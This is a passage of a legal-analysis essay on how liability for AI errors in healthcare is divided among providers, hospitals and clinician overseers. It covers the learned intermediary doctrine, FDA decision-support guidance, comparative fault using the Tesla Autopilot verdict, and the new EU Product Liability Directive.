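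Under *Webb*, a supplier must prove that the buyer received an adequate warning or was so knowledgeable that it knew, or should have known, of the particular danger. The supplier must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would be exposed. Whether that reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on and whether the supplier could practicably have warned those people itself. The court held that a jury could reject Special Electric's defence, even though Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos.

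The second requirement makes *Webb* stricter than the medical doctrine. A drug company does not usually have to show that it had good reason to trust a particular doctor, because courts presume that doctors will do their job. A supplier of asbestos has to show why it trusted the buyer, and the buyer's expertise is not enough if the supplier had reason to think the buyer would conceal the danger. The buyer's task is also simpler than a doctor's, because it only has to pass on a warning, not decide what is best for a particular patient.

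### What the intermediary must be able to do

The learned intermediary doctrine makes sense only if the intermediary is competent, but it does not require anyone to test this. Courts generally infer competence from a medical licence. The court in *Dearinger*, quoted in Reed Smith's *The Learned Intermediary Rule*, reasoned that physicians understand complex drug information in a way that ordinary people cannot. That is true of doctors as a group, but it does not show that a particular doctor understands a particular warning.

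The doctor must also notice the warning. The product cards in *Sterling* and the unread material in *Himes* suggest that doctors often don't, and a manufacturer may know this better than anyone because its sales staff talk to doctors. A court that accepts this should ask whether the manufacturer chose a form of warning that busy doctors would probably read.

Even a doctor who understands the warning needs time to consider the patient. The court in *Reyes* described clinics that gave vaccine to all comers on an "assembly line", often without the time or staff for individual judgements. Timothy Hall, an American law professor, argues that because of changes in health care, the doctrine now gives drug companies near-immunity. His argument is strongest where an insurer's list of approved drugs or a ten-minute appointment leaves the doctor little room for judgement.

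The doctor must also be able to act on the warning. Under Section 6(d), clinicians must be in a position to reduce the risk, which is the nearest the doctrine comes to a test of competence. Clinicians could fail this condition because they lack the necessary skill, not only because they lack authority or time. The condition may matter more for products whose workings a doctor cannot examine. Etkin and Joralemon report that scholars already doubt whether doctors can be real intermediaries for opaque AI systems.

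But the condition depends on what the manufacturer knows or has reason to know about clinicians, and a manufacturer usually knows little about any one of them. Bildsten was an experienced prostate surgeon but a beginner with the robot. Under the doctrine, a warning to him counted as much as a warning to a surgeon who had used the robot 250 times. Harrison was much better placed to tell the two apart, since it had his records and could have watched him operate before letting him work alone.

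## Whether warnings to trained deployers protect AI providers

The learned intermediary doctrine applies only when there is an intermediary, and AI systems do not always have one. Etkin and Joralemon distinguish two ways AI advice reaches patients. Some software advises a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a hospital's records system. Because the clinician still makes the decision, the doctrine may protect the developer against claims that it failed to warn the patient. Other software, such as a chatbot, advises the patient directly. The doctrine does not protect the developer in that case, because no clinician reviews the advice before the patient follows it.

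The bleed detector's provider warned the hospital, which assigned a radiologist to read the scan. A provider in that position has the best chance of arguing that its warning was enough.

### Advice that no clinician sees

The developer of a chatbot for patients can warn patients directly, usually by stating that the product does not give medical advice. But patients lack the training that makes a warning useful to a doctor. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2025 experiment by Shekar and colleagues in which members of the public could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers, and trusted both about equally.

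Jamie Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, which defends manufacturers, expects patients to argue that a disclaimer is inadequate if the product's design invites the use the disclaimer warns against. An example would be a chatbot that lets people upload medical records and ask whether they need emergency care.

A doctor who sees the patient later may not be able to oversee a chatbot's advice, because the patient may not mention it. Etkin and Joralemon want doctors to ask patients whether they have consulted a chatbot, and think that failing to ask could eventually count as malpractice. They cite a survey of nearly 1,700 American doctors, 29% of whom said no patient had ever told them about using AI. A developer could hardly claim that it was relying on a doctor to oversee advice the doctor had not heard about.

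Utah is testing the use of an AI platform, Doctronic, to renew certain prescriptions. When no clinician reviews a renewal, the case for protecting the developer looks as weak as it was for the vaccine maker in *Reyes*.

### No ruling on AI so far

By early December 2026, no known ruling had applied the doctrine to an AI system or refused to. Courts still apply it to ordinary devices. In January, the legal news service Mealey's (2026) reported that a federal judge in Alabama had applied it to a filter implanted in a vein, ruling that the distributor had no duty to warn the patient himself against leaving the filter in too long.

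The closest software case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Supreme Court of Alabama decided in 2023. The program applied set protocols, and the dispute was not about AI. Joshua Sampson, 29, wanted his heart checked because his father had died of a congenital defect. A clinic licensed by HeartWise tested him and sent the measurements to the company, whose software marked each result as normal or abnormal. The report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. His mother said that a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition.

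The court cleared HeartWise of negligence. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Sampson's widow had alleged that somebody interpreted the results carelessly, and interpreting them was not the company's responsibility. On appeal she also argued that HeartWise had designed the program badly, but she had not alleged this in her complaint. The court let her fraud claim over HeartWise's marketing continue, because there was evidence that her husband had relied on what the company said about its tests.

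*AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, an article by Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises health companies, presents *Sampson* as a case in which a careful contract protected the provider. In the firm's reading, HeartWise owed no duty because its licence left the interpretation to the clinic. That is encouraging for providers, but the court did not decide whether the same licence would have defeated a properly pleaded claim about the design. HeartWise also remained in the lawsuit because of its promises to patients.

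### Doubts about the intermediary's expertise

Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that courts may wrongly rely on the FDA's review of medical devices and on doctors' expertise to protect patients from AI injuries. She believes FDA review may do little to prevent these injuries because it has become less rigorous and the agency lacks AI expertise. If judges assume that both safeguards are adequate, injured patients will lose in court even though neither protected them.

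Some types of FDA review protect manufacturers from lawsuits more than others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the agency's strictest process. The Court had been much more willing to allow such claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which involved a device the FDA had cleared because it resembled an existing one. Bleed detectors generally go through clearance, so their makers have more reason to argue that the doctor was the safeguard.

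In *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper with a special focus on children's medicine, Xu (2026) disputes that argument as applied to generative AI, which writes text rather than flagging scans. Xu argues that when a model supports a wrong recommendation with invented evidence, the developer is better placed than a busy clinician to detect the problem.

Xu's main example is a fictional 82-year-old who weighs 58 kilograms and has poor kidney function. A hospital's language model recommends 5 milligrams of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day and cites guideline wording that does not exist. The drug's official instructions recommend half that dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria on age, weight and kidney function, and this patient meets all three. The doctor, short of time, approves the dose and the patient bleeds severely.

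The example is weaker than it looks because the model had extracted the patient's details correctly and a doctor could have checked the official dose in a minute or two. Like the lawyers' invented cases, the error was easy to check. Xu's argument is more persuasive for children, whose doses vary with weight and development. Models are trained on less data about children, and doctors do not always have a paediatric dosing reference available.

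A developer can run a model thousands of times to measure how often it invents a source, and can build in an automatic check that each cited document exists. A clinician sees one answer at a time and cannot do either, but is more likely to notice when an answer does not suit a particular patient. Under Xu's comparison, developers therefore have a strong duty to test and build safeguards, but clinicians keep some responsibility for checking.

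### Arguments for relying on the professional

Yao would keep professionals responsible for verifying AI output if the system gives them adequate information about its uncertainty, its sources and the limits of its scope. He compares them to a doctor who consults a specialist. The doctor has to question the advice, but if the specialist hides their uncertainty, responsibility shifts back to the specialist.

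A developer that conceals such information could be liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to Yao, a claimant must prove that the developer carelessly supplied false information to guide somebody in the course of business, and that this person justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss. In cases like *Mata*, he would assign blame according to how the chatbot presented the invented decisions. The developer might share the blame if the chatbot displayed them as real authorities without any sign of doubt, but the lawyers would be mainly responsible if it labelled them as unverified and told users to check a legal database.

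Yao's proposal usefully makes a provider's protection depend on disclosure. But information about uncertainty will not help with every error. A bleed detector that misses a bleed has, by definition, given that scan a low score, so a confidence figure on the screen could falsely reassure the radiologist. Information about scope is more useful here, because the radiologist can learn from it that a low score is weaker evidence against a thin bleed.

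Lawyers who defend manufacturers also favour the doctrine, and their clients would benefit from it. An article in Innovations Magazine (2022) argues that a physician is still better able than an untrained patient to weigh the risks of an AI device. That is surely correct, but it does not answer Xu, who compares the physician with the developer.

*A New Intermediary* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, is mainly about drug companies. It suggests that the reasoning behind the learned intermediary doctrine becomes stronger when a doctor and an AI system make the same recommendation. This is true only if the doctor reached the recommendation independently, because a doctor who saw the system's answer first may have just gone along with it.

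Holland & Knight (2018), another law firm, describes a court decision that offers better support. A woman had died after taking weight-loss drugs recommended by a computer program. The court considered a doctor qualified to testify about whether the drugs were appropriate, although he was not a software expert. Clinicians can likewise judge many AI recommendations on their medical merits.

### Two warnings for the bleed detector

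Suppose the supplier of the bleed detector is choosing between two warnings. The general one reads, "This system may make mistakes. Verify its output." The specific one says that, in testing, the system missed 30% of acute subdural bleeds thinner than five millimetres, and that a second radiologist must read every unflagged scan of a patient with a head injury before the patient goes home.

A general warning to verify the software's output applies to every scan, so it gives the radiologist no reason to treat one differently from another. A competent radiologist already knows that software makes mistakes, and the warning doesn't specify what to look for or how much checking is enough.

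With the specific warning, the radiologist knows to look again for thin bleeds and how far to trust a clean result. If 1% of injured patients have a thin subdural bleed, a patient with a clean result still has about a 0.3% chance of having one. The radiologist also knows to get a second reading. The warning would not help somebody who could not recognise a thin bleed, so it works only if the hospital has chosen a competent overseer.

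It also lets the hospital estimate how much work the second reading would take for each extra bleed found. Among 1,000 injured patients, ten would have a thin subdural bleed and the software would miss three. If each radiologist independently catches 80% of such bleeds, one reader would miss 0.6 of the three on average and two readers would miss 0.12. The second reading would therefore find about one extra bleed for every 2,000 patients, which at five minutes a scan is roughly 170 hours of work.

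A hospital might reasonably decide it cannot afford this. It could then buy a different product, or ask the supplier whether second readings for patients on blood thinners would be enough. With only the general warning, the hospital would discover the problem after an accident.

After an accident, the hospital's records would show whether a second radiologist had read the scan. It is much harder to tell whether somebody followed an instruction to "verify", because any missed error looks like proof that they did not. A court that accepted such a general warning as enough to protect the provider would come close to making the overseer responsible for every mistake the software made.

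Specific warnings can cause problems too. A radiologist warned about thin subdural bleeds might concentrate on them and overlook something else, and a miss rate from the supplier's tests may not hold for the hospital's patients. A supplier might also demand a second reading that it knows no hospital will provide, so that it has someone else to blame. Its advertising could be evidence of this, for example if it sells the product as a way to save radiologists' time.

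Hogan Lovells advises companies to make clear in marketing and training that an AI tool supplements medical judgement and does not replace it. Saying so may well reduce their legal risk, but a radiologist learns hardly more from it than from the general warning.

### What the FDA expects clinicians to be able to review

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, describes in some detail what a clinician needs in order to check a recommendation. This non-binding guidance explains which software for clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The bleed detector cannot qualify for the exemption because it analyses medical images, but the guidance is still useful for assessing the detector's warnings.

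To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the purpose of the software, and the clinicians and patients it is meant for;
- the medical information it needs as input, how to obtain it and how good it must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the data used, the results of clinical studies and any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely;
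- relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything missing or unexpected in the input.

The FDA also wants developers to put the information most important to the decision first, so that clinicians are not overloaded. A supplier that disclosed the miss rate for thin bleeds only on page 90 of a manual would not satisfy this.

In one FDA example, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarised its performance. The software still fails the test because clinicians cannot tell which parts of the patient's record it considers, whether the developer used separate data for training and testing, or which factors most influenced the recommendation.

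The FDA also does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. A patient's lawyer could quote this against any provider that sells software for emergencies and then argues that the clinician should have caught the mistake. The provider of a bleed detector could reasonably answer that the radiologist can check the scan without reviewing how the software reached its result.

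Xu doubts that large language models can meet the FDA's condition at all. When a model explains its reasoning, the explanation is more generated text and may not reflect how the model produced the answer. The explanation may also cite a real source that does not support the claim. Both are serious problems for the part of the guidance on how the software applied its logic to a particular patient. But a developer can still disclose its data, its test results and the input the model used, even if the model is opaque.

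### A fault the provider could have fixed

A good warning is no defence to a claim that a product's design is defective. The American Law Institute's restatement on product liability generally calls for a reasonable safer design over a warning that leaves a significant risk in place.

Suppose the supplier could have lowered the software's threshold so that it missed 15% of thin subdural bleeds instead of 30%, but gave 20 more false alarms per 1,000 injured patients. The software would then flag one or two more of the ten bleeds. The patient could argue that the extra detections were worth the false alarms and that the supplier should have lowered the threshold. Disclosing the 30% figure would not rebut that argument, and might even help the patient by proving that the supplier knew about the weakness.

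Design claims against AI companies have made some progress. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother claimed that a chatbot's design had contributed to her son's death. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) report that a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the harms she alleged came from defects in its design. According to Etkin and Joralemon, disclaimers in the company's terms of service did not prevent the court from doing so. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling.

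According to Lanphear, some other courts ask whether a particular feature resembles a physical product, some consider the whole platform, and some allow claims about faulty functions but not about expressive content. A missed bleed seems much closer to a faulty function than to expression. However, the patient would find it much harder to prove a defective design in states that follow the strict test for prescription devices in section 6(c) of the restatement.

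### A warning that the overseer never receives

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to give instructions to deployers. *Taylor* shows why an American court might also expect a manufacturer to warn the hospital, but the radiologist may still never see the warning.

AI providers have less excuse than drug companies for relying on someone else to pass on a warning. As Xu points out, the system appears directly in the clinician's workspace. The supplier could display the miss rate for thin bleeds next to every clean result. Under *Webb*, the California decision on asbestos suppliers, a court would consider whether a supplier could feasibly have warned the exposed people itself. An AI provider can often warn the overseer but usually cannot reach the patient.

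But staff will soon stop noticing a warning that appears on hundreds of scans a week. The supplier might do better to show it only where it matters, such as on unflagged scans of patients with head injuries. The hospital would still need the full instructions to plan its training and rota.

If the hospital never passed a clear warning on to the radiologist, it should be responsible for the radiologist's lack of knowledge, as under *FB*. The supplier should share responsibility if it had reason to expect the failure, for instance because its support staff knew the night shift had received no training.

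### A warning about an earlier version

A provider can change its software overnight, after a doctor has read the warnings, whereas a drug stays the same. Holland & Knight's *Digital Health Liability Law in Flux* (2026) summarises a post by Eric Alexander, a litigation lawyer, on how courts may apply the learned intermediary doctrine and the duty to warn of dangers after a sale to software that changes over time.

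As with retesting overseers, a lower overall miss rate does not show that the old warning is still adequate, because an update can also introduce new kinds of error. The old warning would then direct radiologists' attention to the wrong place. The supplier can test for this before release, while the hospital may not notice the update. It therefore seems right for the supplier to lose the old warning's protection as soon as the errors change, and to regain protection only after sending a new warning and giving the hospital reasonable time to retrain its staff.

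Hospitals can also make a warning out of date by changing the system. Xu notes that they may write their own prompts for a language model, connect it to their own documents or train it further on local data. The provider's error rates then no longer describe the system in use, so the hospital should test the modified version.

Settling such disputes requires knowing which model version was running at the time. Xu proposes tamper-evident records that identify the exact version behind each output, along with the input and any sources the model retrieved. Without these records, the parties might not be able to establish which warning applied on the night of the accident.

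### An error that nobody could have caught in time

Some warnings are impossible to follow. For example, software might condense a patient's 400-page medical record into one page and warn the doctor to check the summary against the record. At a minute a page, the check would take nearly seven hours. A doctor with a ten-minute appointment cannot do this, and reading the whole record would defeat the purpose of the software.

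Xu distinguishes formal oversight, in which somebody has to click "approve", from meaningful oversight, which requires a competent reviewer who has enough time and information and does not habitually approve nearly everything. Xu would shift part of the liability to the developer if a wrong and potentially harmful output comes with invented evidence or false confidence, and a competent clinician could not realistically have verified it under normal working conditions.

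The verification condition is the most valuable part of the test, but it is less clear why the test should also require invented evidence or false confidence. A summary that omits a dangerous allergy can be as hard to check, and as harmful to the patient, as one that cites a fake guideline.

Xu also suggests reviewing any system whose outputs clinicians accept more than 95% of the time, because their approval may have become automatic. Xu calls the figure provisional. It would need to change with the system's accuracy, because a perfect overseer of software that is right 98% of the time would accept 98% of its outputs and trigger the review. Inserting deliberate errors and checking whether clinicians catch them would give better evidence of automatic approval.

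The night radiologist's task was not impossible in this sense, because a full reading takes only minutes. Whether the radiologist had those minutes depended mainly on the hospital. But once a supplier receives usage data showing that radiologists spend ten seconds on each unflagged scan, it can no longer reasonably assume that they are reading the scans in full.

### When a shift of responsibility is defensible

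A provider should be able to rely on its warning if all of the following are true:

- It has already fixed the errors that a reasonable change in design would prevent.
- The warning describes the remaining errors in the current version, states how often they occur and explains what to do about them. As in *Hollis*, the provider should not know much more about the danger than the people it is warning.
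- The warning has reached the deployer and, wherever the provider can display it in the software, the overseer.
- A competent overseer could catch the error with the evidence, time and authority that the job normally allows.
- The provider has no good reason to think that the deployer is ignoring the warning, and its own marketing does not contradict it.

The provider should have to prove that it met these conditions, because it holds most of the evidence about the design, tests and updates. *Webb* already places a similar burden on suppliers who claim to have relied on a knowledgeable buyer. A court would also need the deployer's records to assess the condition about time and authority.

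Even then, responsibility should pass first to the deployer, which chose the system and the overseer. The overseer should be responsible only if the deployer passed on the warning and provided suitable training and enough time to act on it. Otherwise, an overseer who never received the provider's warning could be blamed for the harm, despite having had the least power to prevent it.

Outside medicine, many overseers hold no licence, so providers should have to do more before they rely on an intermediary. The provider of software that ranks job applicants could ask the employer for evidence that its overseers had passed a test containing deliberately planted errors. If it sells the software without asking, it has little basis for claiming that it trusted the overseers' competence.

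In the missed-bleed scenario, the supplier told the hospital that a radiologist must read every scan in full. This was a better warning than "verify the output", and the radiologist could follow it if the hospital allowed enough time. But the supplier gave no miss rate and did not mention thin subdural bleeds. If it knew the system was weak at detecting them, it should not be able to rely on the warning. The patient would still have to prove that a better warning would have led somebody to find the bleed.

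## How liability is divided among overseer, deployer and provider

When a warning doesn't protect a provider from liability, other parties are usually at fault too. In the missed-bleed case, the radiologist may have read the scan carelessly, the hospital may have overloaded the night shift, and the provider may have kept quiet about its system's trouble detecting thin subdural bleeds. A court has to decide how much each of them owes the patient, and who bears the loss if one of them cannot pay.

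### The deployer's employees and its own mistakes

Employers are liable for harm that their employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) lists this rule, respondeat superior, among the doctrines courts developed to hold corporations accountable. Under it, the patient can sue the hospital over the radiologist's mistake without proving anything about how the hospital trained or supervised the radiologist.

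The rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors, and American hospitals often buy night-time readings from outside radiology firms. Some courts still hold a hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked there. Otherwise, the patient has to show that the hospital itself was careless.

The leading American case on a hospital's own negligence is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). Dorrence Darling broke his leg, and the doctor on emergency duty put it in a plaster cast. Over the following days his toes became swollen, dark and cold, and surgeons at another hospital had to amputate the leg below the knee. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the jury could find the hospital negligent for having too few nurses able to recognise the developing gangrene, or for not requiring the doctor to consult a specialist. It also let the jury consider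 the hospital's bylaws and accreditation standards as evidence of what it should have done. If a hospital writes a policy on overseeing AI and then ignores it, that policy could be used as evidence against the hospital in the same way.

In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), a surgeon damaged a nerve and an artery in James Johnson's hip, leaving part of his leg paralysed. The hospital had not checked the surgeon's application before allowing him to do orthopaedic operations, although other hospitals had refused or restricted his privileges. The jury put 80% of the blame on the hospital and 20% on the surgeon. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It held that a hospital must ask an applicant's peers about their competence and find out whether they have lost privileges elsewhere, and that it is responsible for knowing what a proper inquiry would have revealed.

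For an AI overseer, a proper inquiry could include the person's results on a test with seeded errors. A hospital that never tested its radiologists could not easily defend itself by claiming not to know that one of them was poor at finding thin bleeds. But the patient would have to prove that a test would have exposed the weakness. That may be difficult, because many states keep hospitals' internal reviews of doctors out of court, and a hospital might claim the same protection for test results. Utah has abolished claims for careless credentialing.

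### A competent overseer with too many scans

Courts that allow credentialing claims usually require proof that the doctor was negligent, so the claim is of little use to a patient whose radiologist was competent and did as well as anyone could have in the circumstances. *Darling* is more helpful because it also covers staffing.

Suppose the supplier requires a full reading of every scan, which takes five minutes, and the hospital sends its only night radiologist 20 scans an hour. The radiologist can fully read at most 12 of them and has to hurry or skip the other eight. If the radiologist misses a bleed in one of those eight, a more skilled colleague might have spotted it at a glance, but nobody could have fully read all 20 scans in the hour.

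It helps to ask whether another competent person in the same post would probably have avoided the harm. If not, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the post, and the hospital's own records of the queue could prove this. Britain's National Health Service recommends a similar "substitution test" to managers deciding how to treat staff after an accident.

The same reasoning applies if the radiologist had time but no power to stop a discharge. The hospital's software might automatically clear unflagged patients for discharge and let a radiologist only add a comment for the day team. A radiologist who saw the bleed and wrote the comment would have done the job competently, but the patient would still go home. In the EU, that hospital would also struggle to show that it had given its overseer the authority Article 26(2) requires.

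The overseer may still be partly responsible in these cases. A radiologist who knew for months that the queue was unmanageable and told nobody has contributed to the danger, though less than a manager who received complaints and did nothing.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

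One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over without reliable speed readings. Elish argues that control had largely moved to the machine while ideas about responsibility had not changed. Arizona's prosecution of the Uber safety driver, but not of Uber, fits this pattern.

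One argument for holding overseers personally liable is that people pay more attention when they have to answer for their mistakes. If only employers could be liable, a safety driver would have less reason to watch the road. Employers cannot watch everyone constantly, and some duties, such as opening a scan before signing the report on it, are entirely within one person's control.

That argument is good for duties an overseer can perform, but much weaker for sustained alertness, because fear of a lawsuit cannot keep somebody vigilant through months of correct results. Too much personal liability may also distort decisions. An anxious overseer may reject many correct outputs. If the mock-juror studies are right about how juries react, the overseer may instead accept wrong outputs, because disagreeing with the machine looks worse in court.

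The law could reasonably keep individual duties but limit them to what the overseer controlled: doing the checks, reporting conditions that make the checks impossible and not defeating safeguards. Individuals can still face professional consequences when an employer or insurer pays the damages. In the United States, a malpractice payment on behalf of a named doctor goes into a national database that hospitals consult when they appoint staff, even if a hospital or insurer pays, unless the payment is only for the hospital's own negligence.

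### Dividing a loss of $3 million

Under comparative fault, a judge or jury gives each party a percentage of the blame. American courts commonly consider how careless each party was, including whether it knew of the risk, and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing a graph of how developers, deployers, users and AI systems influenced one another. This could help a jury notice a party it would otherwise overlook, but the jury would still have to choose the percentages.

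Suppose the patient, who did nothing wrong, suffers a $3 million loss, and a jury assigns 20% of the fault to the radiologist, 50% to the hospital and 30% to the supplier.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $3 million from any one of them, and a party that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others. The difference matters most when a party cannot pay. The table assumes that the radiologist and the supplier can pay in full, and that they divide the insolvent hospital's share in proportion to their own fault.

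| | Share of fault | Several liability, all solvent | Several liability, hospital insolvent | Joint and several liability, hospital insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist (overseer) | 20% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Hospital (deployer) | 50% | $1.5 million | $0 | $0 |
| Supplier (provider) | 30% | $900,000 | $900,000 | $1.8 million |
| Patient receives | | $3 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |

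Under several liability, the patient loses $1.5 million because the hospital has failed and cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the supplier pays twice its share. If the radiologist had only a $1 million insurance policy, the supplier would have to pay the remaining $2 million.

The table shows each party's own share. If the radiologist is an employee, a solvent hospital is also liable for the radiologist's $600,000 and would normally pay $2.1 million in total. The hospital's insolvency also removes that protection, so the radiologist could face a claim that a solvent hospital would normally have paid.

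State rules differ. Florida mostly uses several liability. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $2 million of the patient's loss were economic, the supplier could have to pay all of that plus 30% of the remaining $1 million, for a total of $2.3 million.

If a hospital is insolvent and cannot pay its share of damages, it seems fairer for a negligent supplier to bear the loss than an innocent patient. Joint liability also gives a supplier a reason to ask, before selling to a hospital, whether it has trained overseers and enough insurance. But it would sometimes make a supplier pay for harm caused mostly by a staffing decision it could not control. Requiring deployers of high-risk systems to carry insurance would solve much of the insolvency problem without that unfairness.

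### The Tesla driver and Autopilot

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame between a carmaker and the person supervising its automation. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which could steer and control the car's speed but required the driver to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

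McGee had received many warnings, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Whenever a driver switched on the automatic steering, the screen displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual limited the feature to highways and limited-access roads, and warned of injury or death. In three months, McGee also had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot switched off for inattention, including one on the final journey. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot.

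The driver admitted that watching the road was his job, but testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

Tesla argued that its warnings were adequate and that everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom left both issues to the jury. She considered the relevant danger to be relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and Tesla's name for the system and its public statements could have made that danger less obvious. She treated the on-screen messages as instructions, not warnings, because they did not mention what could happen to a driver who disobeyed them. The manual did, but McGee had never read it. Under Florida law, that would normally have ended the claim. Bloom let it continue because an expert had testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, which could make McGee's failure to read it partly Tesla's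 fault.

The design claims were at least as important. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the plaintiffs argued Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to roads it was designed for and done more to ensure drivers paid attention. One expert thought a longer lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse but had not given him more training or significantly restricted his use of the system. Bloom rejected the argument that McGee had to be the only cause, because Florida law allows an injury to have several causes.

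In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025)). It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee was not a defendant at the trial because he had already settled for an undisclosed sum. His share of the compensatory damages would have been about $86 million. If he paid much less, as seems likely for an individual, the plaintiffs cannot recover the difference from Tesla as compensation.

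Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (*Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Insurance Journal), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was apparently still pending in early December.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups, supports Tesla. It argues that the features the plaintiffs wanted, such as cameras to monitor the driver, were not standard in 2019, and that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for no reason and cause other crashes. The groups fear that companies will abandon safety features if adding one makes them liable for not adding more. This concern about hindsight is serious, but it is less convincing for the lockout, because Tesla had already built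 one and a longer wait would have needed no new kind of technology.

Three states have also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (*Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, from Electrek). The division of fault could affect that calculation, because three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is roughly $128 million, while three times the full amount is $387 million, well above the $200 million punitive award.

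The verdict is some evidence against the bleakest reading of Elish, since the jury blamed the nearest human without excusing the company. But McGee had far more control than the typical operator Elish describes, because he was pressing the accelerator. The case also had no deployer, since McGee owned the car and no employer had chosen, trained or scheduled him. The verdict therefore offers little guidance on a hospital's share of liability. McGee might also have recovered nothing if he had been the one injured, because Marquette Law School notes that most states' comparative fault rules bar recovery by a driver with 67% of the blame.

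### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law makes it harder for a provider to reduce its payment by blaming a careless overseer. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even when the manufacturer was not careless. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates it controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

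Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. Courts may reduce it only for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom that person is responsible. The award might fall if the patient ignored clear advice to return when the headaches got worse, but the radiologist's missed reading would not reduce it.

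In the $3 million example, the patient could therefore claim the whole sum from the supplier if the software was defective, even if the hospital was 70% at fault. The supplier could then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. Where several companies are liable under the directive, they are jointly and severally liable to the patient. A hospital that only uses the software is not normally liable under the directive, but it could become liable by substantially modifying the software.

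The patient still has to prove the defect, and a missed bleed alone is not enough. The directive helps the patient through duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that the defendant can rebut. Bauer notes that one presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Under another, the court presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a supplier that left accuracy figures out of its instructions might face that second presumption.

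Article 15 prevents manufacturers from limiting or excluding their liability to injured people by contract, so neither the hospital's purchase agreement nor a form the patient signed can remove the patient's claim against the supplier.

The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start forward by one day in May. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. Member states must adopt laws implementing the new directive by the same date. If a country is late, a patient generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

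National law still governs claims against the hospital and radiologist. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Bauer sees no replacement in preparation. A patient may therefore find it easier to sue the provider than the deployer, even when the deployer was more to blame.

### The excuse California has abolished

California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. The wording covers providers and deployers, and apparently also an individual overseer who used the system.

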